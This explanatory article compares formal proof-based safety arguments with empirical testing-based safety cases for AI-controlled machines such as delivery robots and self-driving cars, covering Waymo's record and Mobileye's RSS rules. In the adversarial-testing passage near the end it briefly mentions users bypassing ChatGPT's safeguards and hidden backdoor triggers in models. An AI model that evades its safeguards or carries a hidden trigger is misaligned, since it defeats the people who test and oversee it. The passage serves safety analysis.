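# First-principles safety arguments for AI in the physical world, and how they differ from empirical safety cases

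## What is a first-principles safety argument?

A first-principles safety argument consists of a mathematical model of how a machine and its surroundings behave, a formal statement of what must not happen, and a proof that it cannot happen in the model. An empirical safety case, which is more familiar, is based on experience. Engineers operate the machine for a long time in simulation, on a test track or in the street, count what goes wrong, and infer how often it will go wrong later. Makers of cars, aircraft and robots use both methods. Choosing between them has become harder as more of these machines run on neural networks, whose behaviour engineers cannot work out just by reading the code.

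The maker of a delivery robot that carries parcels along pavements could argue in two ways that it will not hit people. (The figures here are invented.) One argument is that the robot has driven 10,000 hours without a collision. The other is a calculation based on the robot's limits. The robot never drives faster than 2 metres per second. Its sensors detect every person within 4 metres, its software applies the brakes within 0.2 seconds, and the brakes slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second. It therefore travels at most 0.4 metres before the brakes act and 1 metre while they act, and stops within 1.2 seconds. A person walking straight at it at 2 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in that time. Together they cover at most 3.8 metres, which is less than the 4-metre detection range, so the robot stops before the person reaches it.

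Both arguments are meant to show that the robot won't hit people, but they fail under different conditions. The first-principles argument relies on the brakes slowing the robot by 2 metres per second every second. If the council repaves a hill with smooth stone, the brakes may no longer manage that, and the argument would then not apply to that hill. The empirical one relies on a clean test record, and the maker can infer little from it about January if the test crew did all their driving in summer.

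### The safety case

Engineers and regulators present both kinds of argument as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, a review of practice in six British industries, uses nearly the same definition. Some probability of harm, called the residual risk, remains after every precaution. To show that a system is acceptably safe, whoever writes the case has to show that this risk is low enough. An empirical safety case relies mainly on testing, simulation or operating experience.

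The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for British nuclear inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), explains a safety case in terms of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about safety, such as "the robot stops before it touches anyone". Evidence is the information that shows a claim to be true, such as brake-test records or a checked proof. The argument is the reasoning that connects them, usually by splitting a broad claim into narrower ones until each can be settled with a document. The robot claim would split into claims about the sensors, the delay before braking, the brakes and how fast people walk. One of the guide's own examples is the claim that a reactor is safe to restart with its graphite in its current condition. "Safe" and "current condition" are vague, so the narrower claims have to define them precisely.

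In this scheme, evidence has value only if it supports a claim, and an unsupported claim is a visible gap. The guide also warns that an elaborate structure of claims can look more rigorous than it is. The Health Foundation lists a related danger, that the safety case becomes a paper exercise disconnected from everyday work.

The safety case comes from the British nuclear industry. In October 1957 a fire in a reactor core at Windscale, in north-west England, released significant quantities of radioactive material, according to the official *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The fire led to the country's first nuclear installations law and its nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The *Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959* let the minister attach safety conditions to a site licence, and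 the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* barred anyone from using a site to run a reactor without a licence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), date the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. One of the standard licence conditions, rather than either Act, obliges the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case, as Wilkinson explains in *Safety Cases* (2002). The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 men in 1988.

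British regulators ask for an argument, where others might use a checklist, because much British safety law sets goals and lets operators choose how to meet them. Wilkinson gives the example of an old factory rule that every dangerous part of machinery "shall be securely fenced", which doesn't specify which parts or what kind of fence. The operator therefore has to give the inspector a reason to believe that the chosen methods work.

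Researchers have since applied safety cases to advanced AI. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues define a safety case as a rationale that AI systems deployed in a specific setting for a limited period are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, with an estimated probability below some threshold such as 0.1%. Feakins and colleagues object that such safety cases rely on the developer's failure to find faults around the time of release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that uneventful test flights are only one part of the case for its safety. They want reasons why a system should be safe, though not proofs, and a clean record provides few such reasons.

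### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives an unusually explicit account of what a first-principles argument needs. It reserves the label "guaranteed safe" for systems with a quantitative guarantee and requires three components to produce that guarantee.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Formally, it is a function that takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and what the machine will observe. The robot's model contains little more than positions, speeds, a delay and a braking rate. That can be enough, since a model needs only as much detail as the safety question requires. But it must cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, err towards including too much.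 A model that includes every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more, is called a sound overapproximation. The robot's model lets pedestrians walk in any direction at any speed up to 2 metres per second and reverse on the spot. Real pedestrians move in fewer ways than this, so a proof that holds for the modelled pedestrians also holds for real ones.

The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. For the robot, it might be "never touch a person while moving." Even a rule this short involves choices about which harms to count. It leaves out a pedestrian who walks into the stationary robot and a cyclist who swerves around it and falls. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a more general, causal definition, in which an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than a default level and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.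 They call this a starting point and admit that it would be very hard to apply inside a complex world model.

The verifier is the procedure that shows, or bounds the probability, that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the robot it is a few lines of algebra. For a machine that runs on a large neural network it would have to be software, and the authors accept results weaker than a full proof, such as an upper bound on the probability of failure. (They grade each of the three components on a scale of strength.)

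Together the components yield a statement of this form:

> If the real surroundings behave in a way the world model allows, the machine as built matches its description in the model, and the verifier is correct, then the probability that the machine violates its specification is at most p.

In symbols, π is the policy (the rule by which the machine picks its actions), m is the world model, and ψ is the specification, which gives each pairing of policy and model a score between 0 and 1. If the score is the probability of staying within the acceptable outcomes, the verifier has to show that ψ(π, m) is at least 1 − p. For the robot, p is zero. The result is a conditional guarantee, as in every first-principles safety argument. Even when p is zero, the guarantee holds only if its stated assumptions hold.

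The guarantee also covers only whether the system meets its specification, and a system can do that and still cause harm. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, distinguishes verification, which checks whether engineers built the system to its specification, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. The fallen cyclist is a problem of validation, which a proof doesn't address.

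### The two arguments side by side

| | Empirical safety case | First-principles safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Form of inference | Induction, from a sample of past operation to future operation | Deduction, from a model and a specification to a conclusion |
| What engineers must assume | Future use resembles the tests | The model includes whatever the real surroundings do, the machine matches its description, and the proof is correct |
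| Situations nobody has met | The record bears on them only as far as they resemble the sample | The proof covers them if the model includes them, and otherwise not at all |
| Effect of a software update | The record belongs to the old version, so engineers test again or argue that the change makes no difference | The proof stands if the update leaves the proved part and its assumptions alone; otherwise engineers redo it |
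| How it fails | Something rare or new turns up that the tests did not contain | An assumption turns out false, and the conclusion no longer follows even though the proof has no error in it |

The row on updates matters for machines whose software changes every few weeks. Suppose the robot's maker replaces the neural network that plans its path. Strictly speaking, the 10,000 hours are then evidence only about the old version. The arithmetic still holds if a separate component enforces it. Engineers call such a component a runtime guard. It is a simple, checked part of the system that overrides a complex controller when the controller's action could become unsafe. The robot's guard limits its speed and triggers the fallback manoeuvre when someone comes within 4 metres. A fallback manoeuvre is the action a system takes when normal operation is no longer known to be safe, and for this robot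 it is braking to a stop.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue on this basis that a developer must pay for thorough testing of every new system, whereas specifications and verification methods, once developed, could be reused for later systems at a much lower marginal cost. This is a forecast, and it fits some updates better than others. The robot's proof still holds if its path planner is replaced, but a new camera requires someone to test the 4-metre assumption again.

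Few real safety arguments are purely first-principles or purely empirical. The robot's proof relies on a braking rate that an engineer had to measure on certain surfaces with certain tyres. The argument from the driving record also depends on a theory, usually unwritten, about which differences between the tests and the street matter. Dalrymple and colleagues hold that tests alone are not enough for safety-critical AI, but they say that a safety case may use "either or both" kinds of argument. They cite bridges as a precedent, reporting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade, once engineers had a deeper theory. Theory probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since calculating a load helps only if the builder also knows from tests how much the steel will bear.

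A fault tree, the standard diagram of how component failures combine, mixes empirical and first-principles arguments. Suppose tests show that the robot's camera and its laser scanner each miss at most one person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, multiplying the rates gives at most one person in a million missed by both devices. But independence is an unsupported assumption unless someone has checked how fog, for example, affects both devices at once.

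### Where the conditions hold, and how they change

Both kinds of argument need a boundary, called the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, people present) for which engineers designed the system. The robot's domain might be dry town pavements with gentle slopes, in daylight. The maker claims nothing about how the robot behaves outside it. In their sketch of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a full specification within set scenarios and a smaller core specification beyond them. They also include monitors that check during the drive whether the assumptions about the domain still hold, so that the car can take a backup action in time if they don't. The monitors help only if the machine can tell that it has left the domain early enough to act, which a robot can't do if it detects ice only by braking on it.

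Conditions can also change inside the domain. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers tested a system and those in which people use it. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a car that has driven a million miles without a test driver stepping in. One might conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, although the statistics of failure-free testing support this only weakly. Then other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. The old figure may no longer apply, even though the roads and the weather are the same.

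Clymer and colleagues distinguish distribution shift from the problem of inputs that are rare enough for tests to miss but common enough to occur in use. A system can encounter such inputs even if the world hasn't changed, because it spends many more hours on the street than it did in tests.

The robot could face a problem like that of the aggressive drivers if children learn that it always stops and start running at it for fun. The 10,000 quiet hours provide almost no evidence about this situation. The proof doesn't assume that people are polite, but it does assume that they move no faster than 2 metres per second. A child running at 4 metres per second covers 4.8 metres while the robot is stopping, so the guarantee no longer holds. The maker can restore it by including running children in the model, but the same arithmetic then requires lowering the robot's top speed from 2 metres per second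 to about 1.2. The wider guarantee therefore reduces permissiveness, meaning how much useful behaviour a safety rule still allows. Deliveries at top speed now take about two thirds longer.

The running children also show why the kind of uncertainty in a model matters. Some of it is randomness that engineers have measured. If the brakes respond late in one stop out of 100,000, the model includes that figure, which becomes part of the residual risk. Ignorance of the right model is harder to handle. Nobody knows the probability that a teenager will jump in front of the robot, and inventing a figure would make the final number look more reliable than it is. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where one can sensibly spread probabilities over the candidate models, and Knightian uncertainty, where one has no good basis for doing so. For human behaviour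 they suggest nondeterminism, in which the model specifies a set of possible actions without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to confirm that the specification holds for every one of them. The robot's model treats pedestrians this way, and it failed with the children because its set of possible actions was too small.

Some critics think the world is too complicated to model. Proponents reply that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a real advantage over a test record, though it applies only to the beliefs that occurred to the modeller. The model may still be wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a robot has been proved never to collide with anyone, it makes ten decisions a second,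 and ε is one in a million. The probability that the property holds is then at least about 96.5% for one hour (36,000 steps) and about 70% for a ten-hour working day. The true probability may be far higher, since most errors in a model will not cause a collision. However, the one-in-a-million figure is itself an estimate that somebody has to defend with evidence.

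## How much can testing alone show?

Engineers would normally use testing to support a figure such as one error in a million steps, and a short calculation gives the amount of testing they need. Suppose each trial independently has the same unknown probability p of failure. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would make this probability less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. After n trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This means that a machine with a failure rate of 3/n or more would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests.

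For the delivery robot, 10,000 hours without a collision support a claim of less than one collision in about 3,300 hours. A claim of less than one model error in a million steps needs three million steps in which nothing happens that the model excludes. At ten steps a second, that takes about 83 hours. This estimate is too optimistic because steps a tenth of a second apart on the same street are hardly independent trials.

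For the million-mile car that Dalrymple and colleagues imagine, the same bound puts the failure rate below one per 333,000 miles with 95% confidence. That limit is three times the rate they suggest. A car that fails every 500,000 miles on average would still drive a million miles without a failure about one time in seven.

### Deaths, injuries and crashes

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. At the time, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

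That is the best case, and by the same statistics, one death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much more driving, because the test has to distinguish two low rates that are close together. The last column below gives the distance needed to detect a 20% improvement with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success.

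| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody can test-drive a car enough to demonstrate its death rate before releasing it, but that a few million miles could show that it matches the human injury rate. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, considers this conclusion right if accident-free driving is the only evidence and neither the car nor its use changes (email quoted in Jones, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025). The public may end up taking part in the test because, as RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out, it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately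 until very many of them are on the road.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a much harder target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the usual requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from just one of the critical systems on board. Under the 3/n bound, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years of nonstop flying for one aircraft, or 340 years for 1,000 aircraft.

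In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies of the system being tested at once, a single failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They examined two ways to shorten the wait and rejected both.

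One approach is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six experimental programs. Even if the trend held, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest rarely do. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

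The other is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the machine acts on the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for every version, just as fog is hard for both the robot's camera and its laser scanner. Such joint failures can also be too rare to find by testing. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably contain no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure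 rate by a factor of more than 300.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by treating probability as a degree of belief. Their assessor starts with no view about the failure rate λ and treats every value as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the assessor's belief about λ has the density t·e^(−λt). A machine with rate λ survives another s hours with probability e^(−λs), and averaging this over the assessor's belief gives t/(t + s). With no other evidence, t hours without a failure therefore give a 50% chance of another t. By this calculation, the delivery robot, after 10,000 hours without a failure, has a 99.9% chance of getting through its next eight-hour day and a 50% chance of getting through another 10,000 hours.

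An assessor who starts out more confident gets better odds, but that extra confidence doesn't come from the test. Anyone who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours must have more or less believed it before the test began. A good track record doesn't justify that belief either. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next project fails.

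None of this rules out very reliable software. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know beforehand that software will be this reliable. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier main conclusion but rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into it. How much testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its maker can do.

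### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has the strongest operating record of any driverless machine. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo says they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, a difference of 55. That works out to about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025, and about 3 serious ones instead of about 58.

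The human figures are estimates, so the comparison depends on the method used to produce them, which Waymo explains on its safety data hub. Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage data from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The agency estimates that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo scales up the human count to match. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 73%. Waymo doesn't correct the human count for serious crashes, which probably makes that comparison less favorable to its cars.

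Chance alone can't explain the difference. If we treat the human estimates as exact, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 79% to 84% fewer injury crashes. The interval for serious crashes is wider, from about 85% to 99%, because there were only three. The reduction also varies by crash type. In Waymo's data to December 2025, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the human figure, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 44% below it.

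An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, supports the result. It covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The institute also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own number, though in Austin the robotaxis crashed 4% more often than people did, according to Clubic. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* cautions that a study of this older, smaller sample doesn't verify the newest percentages.

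Critics have mostly objected to the comparison with human drivers and how it is used. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) collects several objections. One is that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap may mainly reflect the value of automatic emergency braking. This matters more to a buyer choosing between a robotaxi and a new car with a sober driver than to a city deciding whether robotaxis will reduce injuries on its present streets. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures. David Harkey, the president of the insurers' institute, thinks current data collection is too weak to monitor a large expansion.

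The record supports a much weaker conclusion about deaths. Its length is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if nobody dies. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), an Arizona news report, describes a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include the crash. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. Average human drivers would have one or none about a fifth of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, because it includes highways and country roads. According to Clubic, Waymo doesn't yet have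 enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

The cars probably cause fewer deaths, since serious crashes and deadly ones have much the same causes. But this is an inference from how crashes happen, and the count of deaths can't yet confirm it.

### Four weaknesses, and the replies

Rare events are the hardest to learn about by driving, because nearly every mile is uneventful. Developers therefore use accelerated simulation, which makes dangerous situations far more common than in life and then corrects the results for the difference. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one drive in 100,000, and the car hits one in 100 of them. A collision then happens once in 10 million drives. If a simulator makes the pedestrian step out on every second drive, 20,000 simulated drives will produce about 100 collisions. The event is 50,000 times too common in the simulator, so each collision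 counts as 1/50,000 of a real one. The corrected total is 0.002 collisions in 20,000 drives, or one in 10 million. This is the correct rate, and finding it took 1/500 of the 10 million real drives in which one collision would be expected.

The method works only if the simulator is right about how often events occur and which events are possible. If real pedestrians step out ten times as often as the developer assumed, the real collision rate is ten times higher than estimated, and more simulation will not reveal the error. If the simulated pedestrian never trips or turns back, the car is never tested against one who does. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) warns that such mismatches can lead developers to underestimate the risk, and proposes proving an upper limit on it instead. Somebody must also decide whether the machine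 behaved correctly in each run. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts now centred on the equipment that runs and judges them. Fast simulation also helps some machines more than others. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that handles one input a day can be shown to meet the strictest targets in 1.3 years of testing, if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight controller handles ten inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time.

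Software changes also weaken a driving record as evidence. Every repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system. Waymo's totals combine all its software releases. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total, that studies of older safety devices also group different versions together, and that it evaluates each new release separately before use. This is a fair defense of using the totals to measure what robotaxis have done for road safety so far, but a weaker defense of using them as evidence about next month's software. Waymo added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. If one release had driven all of them without a death, the 3/n upper bound on its death rate would still be more than five times the human average. The human benchmark implies about ten serious-injury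 crashes over that distance, so a quarter's driving is enough to show a large improvement in serious injuries.

Because of distribution shift, a safety record applies only to places like those where the machine has worked. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Waymo's cars have met practically no snow in the five cities, and they use only roads mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). In May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service to improve how the cars handle construction sites, according to the Arizona report, although the federal data contained no such crash in Phoenix. Crash counts from city streets could not have exposed the problem. The usual response is to expand one city at a time and count each success as evidence for the process. By the formula for past projects, five good cities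 give a probability of 6/7 that the sixth goes well. That is probably too low for Las Vegas, where Waymo has just started, because the city has a lot in common with Phoenix. But judging which differences between cities matter requires knowledge of how the cars work, which can't be learned from mileage.

The 3/n bound doesn't hold against an adversary, because it assumes that failures occur at random and at the same rate as in the tests. If a certain pattern on a jacket makes the robot's camera miss its wearer, random testing might never produce the pattern, but a vandal who discovers it can wear it every day. Developers therefore hire people to attack the system before its release. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that this finds real faults and gives stronger evidence than ordinary tests, but a later attacker may be cleverer than the hired ones. They note that users bypassed ChatGPT's safety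 measures within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. They also cite work showing that a developer can hide a trigger in a model and make it cryptographically hard to find. Against adversaries, a proof that covers every input in a stated set has a clear advantage over any number of samples, provided the attack lies inside the set.

### The bridge analogy

Dalrymple and colleagues cite the fall in bridge collapses since the 1870s as a success for theory. The analogy is useful for showing that a new design need not fail many times before people can trust it. However, the evidence that the theory worked is a count of collapses over many decades, which is itself operating experience.

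Bridge builders also apply a safety factor to their steel test results. If a beam breaks at 30 tonnes in tests, the engineer may allow only 10 on the bridge. The difference covers rust, poor welds and mistakes in the calculation. This works because load is a single quantity with a predictable effect. A beam that holds one load will also hold any lighter one, so a few tests and a margin cover every load up to the allowed limit.

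Software generally lacks this property, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. It fails on particular combinations of inputs, and engineers often have no measure of stress that they could keep at a third of the breaking point. A neural network that has recognised 10,000 pedestrians may miss the next one because of a shadow.

The delivery robot contains both kinds of part. Its braking behaves like the beam. The robot and a pedestrian together need 3.8 of the 4 metres available, so the brakes can lose about 6% of their strength before the guarantee fails. A maker who wanted a safety factor of two could assume brakes half as strong as measured and reduce the top speed from 2 to about 1.3 metres per second. The assumption that the sensors detect every person within 4 metres has no such margin, because driving more slowly won't help if the software doesn't recognise someone in a long dark coat.

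## What does a safety proof for a moving machine look like?

The delivery robot's proof takes a few lines because the robot is slow and only has to stop. A car on a motorway has to stay clear of other fast cars, whose drivers may brake or swerve without warning. For this harder case, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules with a proof, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

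"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" sets a target of one death per billion hours of driving, which it estimates is a thousandth of the human rate. It seeks a proof of safety because it considers it infeasible to confirm a rate that low by test driving.

RSS applies only to planning, which means deciding when to brake, accelerate or steer. Its proofs assume that the sensors detect the road correctly and that the hardware works. For the sensors, the Mobileye researchers still rely on data. They argue that about 100,000 hours would be enough if the car has separate sensing systems that fail independently. That assumption of independence failed for the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

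### The safe following distance

The simplest case has one lane and two cars driving in the same direction, neither of which ever reverses. The rear car must leave enough room for the worst that can reasonably happen. The front car brakes hard, the rear car is accelerating at that moment and takes a while to react, and then it brakes only moderately. The calculation needs six quantities:

- v_r and v_f are the present speeds of the rear car and the front car.
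- ρ is the rear car's reaction time.
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the reaction time.
- b_min is the weakest braking that the rear car will apply once it reacts.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the front car will apply.

During the reaction time the rear car travels at most v_r ρ + ½ a ρ², and its speed rises to at most v_r + aρ. A car that brakes steadily at a rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The rear car therefore needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2 b_min) to stop, while the front car travels at least v_f²/(2 b_max). The gap has to cover the difference:

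> d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max), or zero if this is negative

Suppose both cars are driving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car has a reaction time of 1 second, during which it may accelerate at 3 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less.

| | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, while reacting | 30 × 1 + ½ × 3 × 1² | 31.5 |
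| Rear car, while braking from 33 m/s | 33² / (2 × 4) | 136.1 |
| Front car, while braking from 30 m/s | 30² / (2 × 8) | 56.3 |
| Required gap | 31.5 + 136.1 − 56.3 | about 111 |

That is 3.7 seconds of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye remark that motorway drivers at this speed often leave much less than 45 metres, so other drivers would keep moving into the gap left by a car with these settings. Most of the distance comes from the choice of constants. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the gap falls to 70 metres. With the original settings, the rear car would need 168 metres if the front car could stop dead. A larger b_max makes the assumption safer but the car less useful in traffic, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values.

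The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it doesn't by itself rule out a collision while both are still moving. Such a collision can't happen if b_min is smaller than b_max, because once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) goes through the possible cases and marks b_min < b_max as crucial.

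This problem would be easy to overlook in a robotaxi with excellent brakes. Suppose the robotaxi is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while a lorry ahead is travelling at 25 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, the formula gives a gap of 4.2 metres, but the vehicles come closest while both are still braking, and avoiding a collision then takes a gap of 6.25 metres. The maker can avoid the problem by entering a lower braking rate than the robotaxi's real one, but this makes the required gap longer.

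### The proof by induction

When the gap is smaller than d_min, the situation counts as dangerous, and the rear car has to make what RSS calls the proper response. For the first ρ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops and the gap is still too small, it stays where it is.

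The proof divides the journey into stretches that each begin with a safe gap. The first begins when the car starts to drive. It has hit nothing so far, and the rule allows it to start only if the gap is safe. If the gap then stays safe for ever, the cars never collide, because the gap can't shrink to nothing without first becoming dangerous. If it does become dangerous, the rear car makes the proper response, and the formula guarantees enough room for it. Then either the gap becomes safe again, or the car stops and waits until it is. In both cases the car reaches another safe gap without a collision, so the same argument applies to every later stretch.

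In the motorway example, d_min is just large enough to prevent a collision. Suppose the gap is exactly d_min when the front car starts braking fully and the rear car starts accelerating. One second later, the front car has covered 26 metres and slowed to 22 m/s, while the rear car has covered 31.5 metres and reached 33 m/s. The gap is now 105.9 metres. The rear car needs another 136.1 metres to stop and the front car another 30.3. The difference is also 105.9 metres, so the cars come to rest just touching. With any larger initial gap, they would not touch.

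"This car will never run into the one ahead" is a claim about the whole future, which nobody can observe. The condition in the proof uses only the current gap, the two cars' current speeds and some constants, so the car's software can check it many times a second without predicting what the driver ahead will do. Hasuo makes this explicit by defining a safety rule as a condition that can be checked at once, paired with a response that avoids a collision if it begins while the condition is true. A whole journey is free of collisions if, at every moment, either such a condition holds or the car is carrying out a response that began when its condition held. Engineers can also use the condition to trigger a backup controller.

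The method extends to heavy traffic because the software can deal with one neighbour at a time. Each neighbour puts a limit on the car's acceleration, and obeying the strictest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules to make this possible. If the rules also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

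### Five rules and three claims

The following distance belongs to the first of five rules, which the Mobileye researchers based on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others:

1. Don't hit someone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

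For cutting in, RSS adds a safe sideways distance, calculated in much the same way. A situation is dangerous only when the cars are too close in both directions, since they can't collide otherwise. The proper response depends on which distance became too small last. If one car is following another, the rear one brakes. If they are side by side, they must stop drifting towards each other. A driver who swerves into a gap that is too short has therefore broken the rules, and the driver behind has not.

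Under the third rule, a car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction, if it has room to stop. Under the fourth, the planner must allow for vehicles hidden behind a building, but only up to a reasonable speed. If it had to allow for any speed, the car could never pull out of a side street. The fifth rule requires the car to brake or swerve to avoid a driver who is breaking the rules, as long as it still follows the rules toward everyone else.

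People often confuse three claims about a car that follows these rules: that it never crashes, that it never causes a crash, and that nobody crashes if everyone follows the rules.

No one can guarantee that a car on a public road will never crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If they all close in, the car can't avoid a collision, and the only way to rule this out is to keep the car off the road.

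The claim that the car never causes a crash is true mostly by definition. In RSS, a car is responsible for a crash if it failed to make the proper response to the dangerous situation that led to it, so a car that always makes the proper response is never responsible. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) states this as a theorem and adds that it is obvious from the definition. The paper also points out that a policy with no rules would satisfy the theorem, since nobody could break one. The claim is useful only if courts and the public accept the definition of responsibility, and if somebody is responsible whenever two cars collide.

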